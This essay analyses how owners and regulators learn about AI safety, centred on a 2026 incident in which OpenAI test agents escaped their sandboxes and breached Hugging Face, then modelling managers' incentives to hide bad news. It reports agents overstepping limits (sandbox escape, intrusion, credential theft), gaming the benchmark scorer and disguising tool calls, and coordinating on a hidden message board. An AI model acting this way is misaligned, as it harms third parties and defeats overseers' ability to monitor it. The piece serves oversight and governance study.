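# Replacing Managers or Compelling Information: What Owners and Regulators Can Learn about AI Safety

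## Owners, regulators and the evidence about AI safety

Corporate governance and regulation are two ways of controlling what a company does. In corporate governance, the owner (whoever holds the votes to elect and remove directors) chooses a board. The board hires and dismisses management, the executives who run the company day to day and control its records. A regulator can seldom dismiss anyone, but the law may allow it to demand documents and testimony, inspect a firm on site, require reports and punish false ones.

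A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and keep nearly all the evidence about how those models behave before release on their own servers. The owner of such a company may be a group of private investors, a foundation, a trust or a state, and Washington is debating whether the US government should take stakes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit owner, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board oversees safety practice. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses new models and advises management. On paper, the foundation's directors have a line of command to the people who run the tests, but this does not guarantee that information from those people reaches the directors.

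### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

A board and a chief executive are enough to set out their model. Several projects are possible, and nobody can tell them apart without studying them. Some are so bad that a board that knows nothing does better to approve nothing than to choose at random. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the chief executive with probability e, and each can raise the odds by spending effort. An informed board picks the project it likes best, which is worth B to it. If only the chief executive is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, and the board approves it, because its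 one alternative is to do nothing. With probability α his favourite is also the board's favourite; otherwise the board gains nothing. Leaving out the cost of effort, the board can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The second term comes entirely from decisions over which the chief executive has real authority. With E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the chief executive picks 81 projects for every 10 that the board picks, although the board keeps its right to overrule him, and about four fifths of the board's expected gain comes from approving his choices. To win back some of that authority, the board has to raise E, which takes time and expertise. In the model, raising E also gives the chief executive less reason to find things out, because he expects the board to overrule him more often.

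The model assumes that an uninformed board can fall back on doing nothing, which is too optimistic for an AI company. At a frontier developer, training runs and tests go on whether or not the directors understand them, so an uninformed board has in effect approved whatever the staff are doing. Removal power, the right to dismiss directors or executives, is also formal authority, and to use it well an owner has to know whom to dismiss and why.

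### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, with a computer and tools. OpenAI was testing its public model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

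The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments without open internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. They first used it to leave one another messages, then exploited flaws in its code to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

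OpenAI staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity; responders trace it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
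| 5–6 July | Responders find that an intruder has administrator control of Artifactory, rebuild it and report the flaw | OpenAI's incident responders; JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, learns of the flaw |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous AI agents, model unknown | The public |
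| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags activity in Artifactory | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare records | OpenAI and Hugging Face learn whose agents they were |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part | The public |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data. By then Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and a good reconstruction of the attack, but it still could not tell which model was behind it. The two companies found the answer by comparing their records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next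 day.

### What METR could see

OpenAI then agreed terms for an outside investigation with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on 29 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and about 95% of those ran on the unreleased model.

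An oversight in the benchmark had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they could forge the answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts for signs of cheating (as far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had built no such check), and the attack seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators had instead believed that the agents were looking for benchmark material and reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They had a record of what the agents did, but only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which is the better guide to motive, insofar as it is a guide at all.

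OpenAI gave the three investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board and, by the last visit, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to read more text than three people could have read in the time. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not query the unreleased model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask its staff for data.

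OpenAI also set much of the investigation's scope. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the agents' activity in May and the later part of their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, up to 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed thirty excerpts of raw reasoning in the published report, compared with more than a hundred in the private one. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They added that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgement calls in the drafting, but that they stood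 by their substantive claims. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the evidence consists of

Technical safety evidence is the material an outsider could use to judge whether an AI system is safe. At a frontier developer, it consists of training and agent logs, the results of tests with safeguards switched off, access to unreleased models, incident records and internal dissent. These types of evidence differ in who holds them and in how likely an outsider would be to notice something missing.

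The developer's research and security staff hold the logs, but an outsider can sometimes detect a gap by comparing one record with another. Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each, and estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This check required both the messages and the transcripts. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI ran a broader search and produced 1,196. The agents themselves created some gaps. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent had disguised the command it really ran, though the investigators found only small trials of the technique. The inquiry did not cover training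 logs, so the public must rely on OpenAI's account of them. OpenAI acknowledged that models had sometimes earned reward in training after exploiting their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A developer's evaluation teams hold the results of tests run with safeguards off. An outsider who tests the public product cannot reproduce those results, because its classifiers are on, and cannot tell when the company has run a test without disclosing it. Readers can miss a good deal even when a score is published. Someone who saw only an ExploitGym score would not learn that some of the tasks were impossible or that the agents had spent days trying to deceive the scorer.

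Outsiders are most likely to miss unreleased models, since they may not know that the models exist. Only a few of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind the break-in, and the public heard of it because it got out. OpenAI redacted some of the METR report's context on how it had trained and used the model. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover such a model at all.

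Security teams hold incident records in alerts, tickets and on-call notes. If an incident touches another company, that company has records too, and a gap may come to light, as one did on 20 July. Otherwise, outsiders depend on the developer's count. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control over its agents but had told his investigators of more than 80, IBTimes UK reported. The allegation is untested, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The larger number also exceeded what outside researchers had found on their own, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). So the state knew that some 50 incidents were missing from the public record only because OpenAI had told it the total, and it complained that it still lacked the details. OpenAI replied that the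 suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Some employees keep their dissent to themselves or share it only on their phones. Later in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had raised concerns about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out, but the researchers dispute that. Whichever account is right, an outsider who sees no dissent at a company can't tell whether its employees have no objections or are afraid to raise them.

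### What anyone could have known on 7 July

If a director of the foundation had asked OpenAI's management, on the day the cyber tests resumed, whether anything was wrong, an honest answer would have been that agents had taken over the package store, and that staff had rebuilt it and reported the flaw. A director with the right training might have found that alarming enough to stop the tests. But the answer would probably have left out the message board, because, as OpenAI later wrote, the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized its significance. The company's account of May, June and early July mentions an internal team, on-call staff and incident responders, but no director. Whoever was on call had the real authority over the ExploitGym run on 27 June.

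The board may have had some warning. Five people told Reuters that staff warnings about security had reached executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of the Reuters report. The warnings concerned broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. Reuters' sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without rigorously reviewing the security of each change. This information would have justified an audit, but no one would have learned from it that agents were talking to one another.

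A regulator would have had less information. Before 16 July the public had no sign of trouble, and JFrog knew only about a flaw in its own product. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have obtained the 27 June alert and the 5 July incident file, but it would have needed a reason to ask, and nobody outside OpenAI could have given it one.

Nobody read much of the evidence. In August, OpenAI estimated in hindsight that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the estimate is right, the logs contained a warning that the people an owner could have dismissed did not know about.

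The owner's power still looks formidable because it extends to the executives who decide what staff log, which tests they run, who may see the results, and whether outsiders come in for six days or not at all. The owner can usually use this power without going to court. A regulator can compel the company to hand over records, but only if it knows what to ask for. The question is whether the owner's power over executives can substitute for the power to compel evidence.

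## Why managers hide bad news from someone who can dismiss them

An owner depends on executives for information and also decides whether they keep their jobs. Suppose a chief executive learns that one of his company's AI systems is unsafe, and the owner has not noticed. If he admits it, the owner may dismiss him. If he reports that all is well, the problem may never come out. But if it surfaces later through an audit, a leak or an accident, he is certain to lose his job and may face a penalty for the false report.

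### The disclosure condition

Four quantities decide which course costs him less:

- W, the value of the job to him, in future pay, status and influence;
- q, the chance that the owner dismisses him after he admits the problem;
- p, the chance that someone finds the problem after he has hidden it;
- F, the misstatement penalty, meaning the fine or criminal sanction that he personally bears for giving false information.

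Admitting the problem costs him qW on average. Hiding it costs him p(W + F), since if someone finds it he loses the job and pays the penalty as well. He does better by admitting it when

qW ≤ p(W + F).

This disclosure condition is a special case of a general rule about lawbreakers. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled an authority that examines people at random, punishes the offenders it finds, and imposes a smaller sanction on those who come forward. An offender comes forward if the smaller sanction is no greater than the full one multiplied by the chance of an examination. For the chief executive, the smaller sanction is qW and the full one is W + F.

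Suppose a manager's job is worth $10 million (W), he has an even chance of being dismissed if he admits a problem (q = 0.5), and a hidden problem has a one-in-ten chance of coming out (p = 0.1). With no penalty for hiding the problem, admitting it costs him $5 million on average and hiding it costs $1 million, so he hides it. If he also has to pay a penalty (F) when a hidden problem comes out, hiding costs him p(W + F) on average. For that to reach $5 million, F has to be $40 million. If examinations raise p to 0.3, a penalty of about $6.7 million is enough. In general, F has to be at least W(q/p − 1), so better detection reduces the necessary penalty most when p is low. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, reduces it from $40 million to $15 million.

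If F is zero, W cancels and the condition becomes q ≤ p. The manager risks the same job either way, so his choice depends only on which course is more likely to lose it. A board that doubles his pay to encourage candour doubles his loss whether he is dismissed for admitting the problem or for hiding it, so his choice stays the same. When there is a penalty and q exceeds p, a raise makes things worse. At q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, every extra $1 million of W requires another $4 million of F. A reputation for dismissing people at the first sign of trouble doesn't help either, because it raises q and leaves p unchanged.

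An owner controls q, and controls W through pay. It can raise p by hiring auditors, and it can write a contract that makes a dishonest executive forfeit money, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone. Legislatures set F, and a regulator with the right to examine a company raises p.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The calculation describes a manager who knows about the problem, considers only money, treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as a loss of $1 million, and makes the choice once.

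A penalty smaller than $40 million is enough to make a risk-averse manager report bad news, because hiding it is the bigger gamble when F is large. Kaplow and Shavell found that their main results still hold when people are risk-averse. But when F is zero, the manager's attitude to risk makes no difference, because he can lose the same job either way and even a very cautious person prefers the smaller chance of losing it.

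Few managers could pay $40 million. Kaplow and Shavell cap the fine at the offender's wealth, so a lower fine requires a higher probability of detection, p. If the most a manager can pay is $15 million, p has to reach 0.2. A manager's wealth doesn't limit a prison sentence, and the threat of prison makes confessions easier to obtain. If every guilty manager confesses, none has to serve a sentence. A fine that the company pays for the manager adds nothing to F, the penalty he faces.

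Delay makes hiding more attractive, because a manager who conceals a problem goes on drawing his salary until somebody finds it. If he has enjoyed half the value of the job by then, his expected loss from hiding is only p(W/2 + F), and the penalty needed to deter him rises from $40 million to $45 million.

Managers may also not know the bad news. Some OpenAI leaders had not grasped what the agents' message board meant, so no penalty for lying could have made them warn anyone about it. A penalty that applies only to deliberate lies may even give managers a reason not to find out. Examiners also make mistakes. If they miss the problem four times in ten, p is only six tenths of the chance of an examination. If they sometimes fault a safe system, they punish managers who told the truth. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with errors, the authority punishes only innocent people for false reports,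 because everyone guilty has already confessed. That is a serious problem in a field where competent people disagree about whether a system is safe.

A chief executive hears of problems from people he can dismiss, and they must decide, as he does, whether to pass on bad news. If a warning has to go through three people and each passes it on four times in five, it reaches the owner about half the time. Each of them acts on his own guess at q. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers gave their former colleagues reason to raise that guess, even if the company's account of it is true. A bonus that depends on launching a system also gives people a reason to hide its faults. Some people will still report a danger out of conscience, whatever happens to them.

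### What a report of "safe" is worth

Because managers differ in conscience, wealth and nerve, some will admit bad news to an owner even if most do better by hiding it. Suppose an owner thinks that one system in five is unsafe, and that managers of unsafe systems admit it one time in ten. Of 100 systems, 20 are unsafe. Managers admit that 2 are unsafe and call the other 98 safe, though 18 of those 98 are unsafe. The owner therefore learns little from a report of "safe", which lowers the estimated chance that a system is unsafe only from 20% to 18/98, or about 18%.

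Now suppose an examiner looks at all 100, catches 60% of the unsafe ones and never faults a safe one. The examiner catches 12 and passes 88, of which 8 are unsafe, so the owner's estimate falls to about 9%.

Examining is even more valuable than that, because a manager who expects an examination may admit the problem first. If every system faces an examiner who catches 60% of problems, then p is 0.6. This is higher than the 0.5 chance of dismissal after an admission, so the manager does better by admitting the problem even with no penalty. If the examiner has time for only half the systems, p is 0.3, and the $6.7 million penalty is again necessary. Kaplow and Shavell also worked out whom an authority should examine when there are several kinds of offence. In their best scheme, it is most likely to examine people who report no offence, and it never examines those who confess to the worst one.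 An examiner with a small staff should therefore spend most of its time on the systems that managers call safe.

Counting admissions can easily mislead an owner. If the board dismisses two executives for admitting problems and nobody admits any the following year, the record looks better even though 20 in 100 systems are still unsafe.

### When silence counts as bad news

Perhaps the owner could learn more by being suspicious of silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the classic argument that such suspicion can lead people to disclose everything. Suppose that companies score between 1 and 10 on a test and may publish the score or keep quiet. A company with a 10 publishes, since silence can only make buyers think worse of it. Buyers then know that a silent company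 has at most a 9, so a company with a 9 publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only companies with a 1 stay silent and buyers can infer their score.

Milgrom explicitly assumes that a salesman can conceal data but cannot misreport them, for example because a demonstration would expose him or because truth-in-advertising laws forbid it. He also assumes that the buyer can check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. An owner whose only power is to dismiss people has neither assurance. A penalty for misstatements would deter false reports as the advertising laws do, and access to the company's records would help the owner see whether anything was missing.

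Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Directors who read ten test results out of a thousand are in much the same position, and should assume that the other 990 are no better than the worst of the ten.

Managers withhold information far more often than this argument implies. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why they withhold even information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He argued that they can do so because the audience cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Suppose the company tests only half of the same 100 systems and publishes only good results. The owner receives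 no report on the 50 untested systems, 10 of which are unsafe, or on the 10 tested systems that proved unsafe. Of these 60 systems, 20 are unsafe, so the lack of a report raises the owner's estimate that a system is unsafe from 20% to 33%. If the owner knew that the company had tested every system, it could conclude that any system without a report was unsafe.

Milgrom noted but set aside the case in which outsiders cannot tell whether managers have anything to disclose, which is the usual case in frontier AI. A director of OpenAI's foundation could have inferred nothing on 7 July from management's silence about a message board, because there might have been no message board, or no senior person who understood it. A rule that obliges a company to run certain tests and record that it ran them would make silence informative again, even before anyone demands the results.

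Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that can be sued for failing to disclose bad news. In the model, these firms volunteer less good news because their silence is already reassuring. Marinovic and Varas still concluded that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information out, particularly when the information is proprietary, as much of what AI developers know about their own models is.

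### Paying for bad news

Where the law sets no penalty, an owner can make admission cheaper instead. Suppose the contract promises severance pay, S, to an executive whom the board dismisses after an admission, and nothing to one whom it catches hiding a problem. With F at zero, the condition becomes q(W − S) ≤ pW, and with the earlier figures $8 million of severance is enough. (S has to stay below $10 million, or managers of safe systems would profit by inventing faults.)

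Severance of $8 million or a penalty of $40 million would each make the manager candid, but they affect his earlier behaviour differently. With the penalty, running an unsafe system costs him $5 million on average, because he admits it and then faces an even chance of losing a $10 million job. With severance it costs him $1 million, exactly what it cost when he hid the problem. Severance therefore gets the owner the truth while leaving the manager's incentive to avoid running an unsafe system unchanged. This is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's general result that an authority can be lenient to people who confess, up to the point where confessing and hiding cost the same, without encouraging the offence.

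An owner has to pay more for honest reports if it uses them to cancel projects. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager whose effort the owner cannot see. The manager learns the project's chance of success and reports it, and the owner then either cancels the project or lets it run. If the owner only uses the report to hedge, say by licensing an alternative technology, it pays nothing extra for honesty, because the project still runs to the end and the outcome is evidence of how hard the manager worked. If the owner cancels, nobody learns how the project would have ended, so the owner loses that evidence and has to pay more for success to keep the manager working. In the best contract, the manager earns most for a success, least for a failure he did not announce, and something in between for bad news that leads to cancellation.

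To illustrate the paper's formulas, suppose success earns the owner $52 million, failure loses the owner the same amount, and working hard costs the manager the equivalent of $1 million in effort. If he slacks, the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If he works hard, higher chances become more likely, and the probability that the chance is below z falls from z to z².

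| Owner's policy | Bonus for success | Payment for bad news | Expected pay | Owner's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never cancel, ask for no warning | $6.0m | none | $4.0m | $13.3m |
| Cancel below a 50% chance of success | $12.0m | $6.0m | $8.5m | $13.2m |
| Cancel only below a 35% chance | $8.4m | $2.9m | $5.7m | $15.0m |

Any project with less than a 50% chance of success loses money on average, so an owner who learns that a project's chances are below that wants to cancel it. Yet the owner does best by promising in advance to let projects with a 35% to 50% chance go ahead. If the manager doesn't believe the promise, he expects the owner to cancel anything below 50%, and asking him for bad news leaves the owner slightly worse off than never asking. Levitt and Snyder show that, in general, an owner who cannot make a binding promise may give up on early warning altogether.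 They add that a lack of systematic data rules out a direct test of the model, so they offer only anecdotal support for it.

### Whether an owner can promise not to dismiss

In that example the owner promises not to cancel a project. A promise to keep the manager is harder to make, because the bad news may be about the manager himself. *CEO Replacement under Private Information* (Inderst and Müller, 2009) models a chief executive who privately learns whether he is still the right person for the job and can avoid replacement by withholding what he knows. In the model, no chief executive ever leaves without severance. But severance also rewards a chief executive who slacks and then leaves, so pay on the job has to rise with it. If slacking is worth $2 million to him and he has a 20% chance of replacement, staying has to be worth at least $2.5 million more than leaving ($2 million divided by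 0.8). That gap gives him a reason to stay, and even under the best contract some chief executives stay who should go. A cap on severance, perhaps after a public outcry, keeps more of them in place. Better accounting reduces the severance the board has to pay.

Inderst and Müller also found a commitment problem. A board that wants its chief executive gone will be tempted to add to his severance when the time comes, and if he foresees this, he has less reason to work hard until then. The published version, *CEO Replacement Under Private Information* (Inderst and Mueller, 2010), puts more weight on steep incentive pay, which may induce a bad chief executive to quit more cheaply than severance because he can expect to earn little by staying. This remedy is doubtful for AI safety because a company can make good money from an unsafe model until something goes wrong, and in the meantime steep incentive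 pay would reward the manager for staying and keeping quiet.

According to Vladimirov's *Contract Length and Severance Pay*, a long contract with severance protection can discourage a manager from concealing what he knows, but it makes him more expensive to replace. Theorists disagree about whether boards dismiss too rarely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) describes a model in which a chief executive's private information can lead to dismissal more often than is efficient. The post links this to earlier empirical work suggesting that boards of large firms fire too many chief executives, though those estimates were not statistically significant. If the estimates are nevertheless right, q is higher than it should be, and candour is harder to get.

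With no penalty and p at 0.1, the owner has to promise that nine out of ten managers who admit a problem will keep their jobs. Once the owner has heard the admission, it has a strong incentive to break that promise. A shareholder with many companies might keep it to protect its reputation with other managers. A foundation that owns one company has fewer chances to show that it keeps its promises. A promise of severance is easier to believe because a court can enforce it, but severance gives the manager money without protecting his job.

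Levitt and Snyder suggest some ways around this. The owner can let the manager decide whether to cancel a project and fix what he earns if he does, so that it doesn't matter if the owner changes its mind. In an AI company, someone who halts a dangerous training run would keep most of the pay he would have earned by finishing it. An owner can also ask people who are not responsible for the problem. Independent auditors have no reason to hide somebody else's mistake, although an auditor who later realizes he missed something has a reason to hide that.

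The promise also weakens discipline. A manager who expects to keep his job nine times out of ten after admitting to an unsafe system has little to fear from building one, and he may go on running the company that built it. The promise is least believable for the gravest faults, where the owner gains most by dismissing him. Suppose q is 0.05 for a minor fault and 0.9 for one that could cause a disaster, with p still at 0.1. The manager will admit the minor fault even if there is no penalty for hiding it, but he will hide the grave one unless the penalty is at least $80 million.

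## Replacing executives and directors

A chief executive has reason to fear an owner only if the owner can remove him. In an ordinary company, shareholders vote on the directors and the directors vote on the chief executive, so an owner who wants a new chief executive has to persuade the board or replace it.

### Two votes

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, like most of America's largest. Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. They need a majority of all shares entitled to vote, so if only 80% of shares vote, a removal needs more than 62.5% of the votes cast. A company can make removal harder by staggering its directors' terms, so that a third of the seats come up each year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, such as serious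 misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

How quickly shareholders can replace directors depends on the company's charter and bylaws. Some companies let shareholders call a special meeting or act by signing a written consent. Many listed companies allow neither, so shareholders have to wait for the annual meeting. A sole shareholder can replace the board the same day.

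In Britain, section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority of the votes cast, regardless of his contract. Holders of 5% of the voting shares can make the board call a meeting. Whoever proposes the removal must give the company 28 days' notice, and the director may speak at the meeting and have the company send shareholders his written reply. A removed director keeps any claim to compensation.

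Once the owner has a friendly majority on the board, those directors can dismiss the chief executive in an afternoon by voting at a properly called meeting. The chief executive's contract affects only how much the dismissal costs. The board then needs someone to run the company the next morning. If it has not lined up a successor, it usually appoints an interim chief executive from among the remaining executives, who worked for the person it has just dismissed.

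None of these rules requires anyone to produce evidence. Delaware shareholders need no grounds to remove a director. A listed American company must announce a chief executive's departure within four business days but need not explain it. The closest thing to testimony in either procedure is the written reply from the British director whom shareholders are about to remove.

### Stakes with and without votes

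Whether a public stake in an AI company would carry the power to remove executives or directors depends more on the class of share and the contract than on the stake's size. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of promised federal money into about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly every question. The stake did well as an investment, since Intel's shares had quadrupled by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). But it gives the government almost no way to find out what goes on inside the company.

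An investor with a much smaller holding can still replace directors if shareholders can elect the whole board, as they could at ExxonMobil in 2021. That year Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of the oil company, won three board seats by persuading larger shareholders to back its candidates.

President Donald Trump confirmed on 5 June 2026 that officials were discussing public stakes in AI companies. Under such an arrangement, he said, "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). The idea came partly from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested that the shares could seed a fund that pays dividends to households. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had proposed a 5%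 stake in each leading company. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to compel companies to transfer 50%. Trump said the two were not "that far apart" on the economics.

The table applies these percentages to the companies' current charters, assuming that existing shareholders hand over ordinary voting shares and that the government makes no promise about how it will vote.

| Stake | Ordinary Delaware company | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
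| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Can campaign for votes | Elects nobody | About 2.5% of general votes |
| 9.9% | Can campaign for votes | Elects nobody | About 5% of general votes |
| 50% | One share short of removing directors, though enough to win nearly any election | Elects nobody | About 25% of general votes |

At OpenAI the foundation appoints every director, and at Anthropic the founders hold a special share that lets them outvote everyone else on general matters. Congress could override these charter provisions in the law that created the stakes. Otherwise, Sanders's 50% stake would bring in a great deal of money but would not give the government the power to dismiss anyone at either company.

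In the autumn, without any shareholder vote, Trump pressed for Jensen Huang to return as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Huang had resigned in mid-November after press reports about his personal relationships. The board set up a committee to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, then refused his offer to return. Trump said publicly that the company would rehire Huang "if they were smart". Three days later the directors announced that they had unanimously rehired him, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. They said that government officials had helped convince them that he posed no security risk, but Nvidia did not name the officials or disclose what they had told the board.

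The board faced pressure from others besides Trump. Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people had signed an open letter for Huang, about 10,000 of them Nvidia employees by the organizers' count, and that the shares rose by roughly a third in early trading on the news. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration who had spoken to the board and what they had said. After two changes of chief executive in two weeks, the public knew little more than it had from the first press reports.

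### What boards dismiss for

Boards of large American companies openly dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives each year. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is, from profits and from its own impressions, and replaces him once its opinion falls far enough. For the model to produce so few dismissals, the average board must act as though replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of that to entrenchment, meaning that directors find dismissal unpleasant or risky for themselves, and estimates that shareholder value would rise by about 3% if this reluctance disappeared.

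That estimate depends on counting dismissals correctly, which is hard when companies describe them as retirements. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2021) avoided relying on these labels by comparing how often chief executives leave when results are good and when they are bad, and attributing the extra departures to poor performance. For example, if 8 in 100 leave each year at thriving companies and 16 in 100 at struggling ones, poor results account for half the departures at the struggling companies. They estimated that between 38% and 55% of all departures would not have happened had performance been good. If one chief executive in ten leaves in a given year, then about four or five in a hundred lose their jobs because of poor results, at least twice as many as the 2% whom boards visibly fire. Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem to learn slowly about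 chief executives' ability.

So the threat of dismissal is real, but in both studies it depends on financial performance. Companies report accounts every quarter, auditors check them, and directors can compare them with a competitor's. Boards are so drawn to visible numbers that they act on them even when they learn little about the person from them. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures and found that a board is roughly twice as likely to force out its chief executive when the whole industry's performance falls from very good to very bad.

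Boards receive evidence about AI safety irregularly, through management, and usually in a form that only specialists can read. Directors cannot compare this quarter's monitoring alerts with a rival's. Some of the evidence looks like good news, because a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers also scores highly on a capability test. A board that hesitates to dismiss an executive because it perceives the cost as $200 million will not do so over an alert that its own security staff consider minor.

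Boards do act on misconduct. PwC's *CEO Success* study, which follows the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, found that ethical lapses accounted for 39% of forced departures in 2018, more than poor financial results did. These lapses included fraud, bribery and environmental disasters, which directors often learn about from the press or the police. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people by March 2019, and the board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that December. By then regulators had grounded the aircraft for nine months, and a week earlier Boeing had announced that it would stop building it. A safety failure can lead a board to dismiss its chief executive, but Boeing's directors acted after the failure had become public and very expensive.

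### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and two other outsiders, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the business. It had no shareholders who could vote the directors out, and the directors owed investors no duty to raise profits.

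The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees held valuable equity, and the dismissal seemed likely to wreck a valuation of more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

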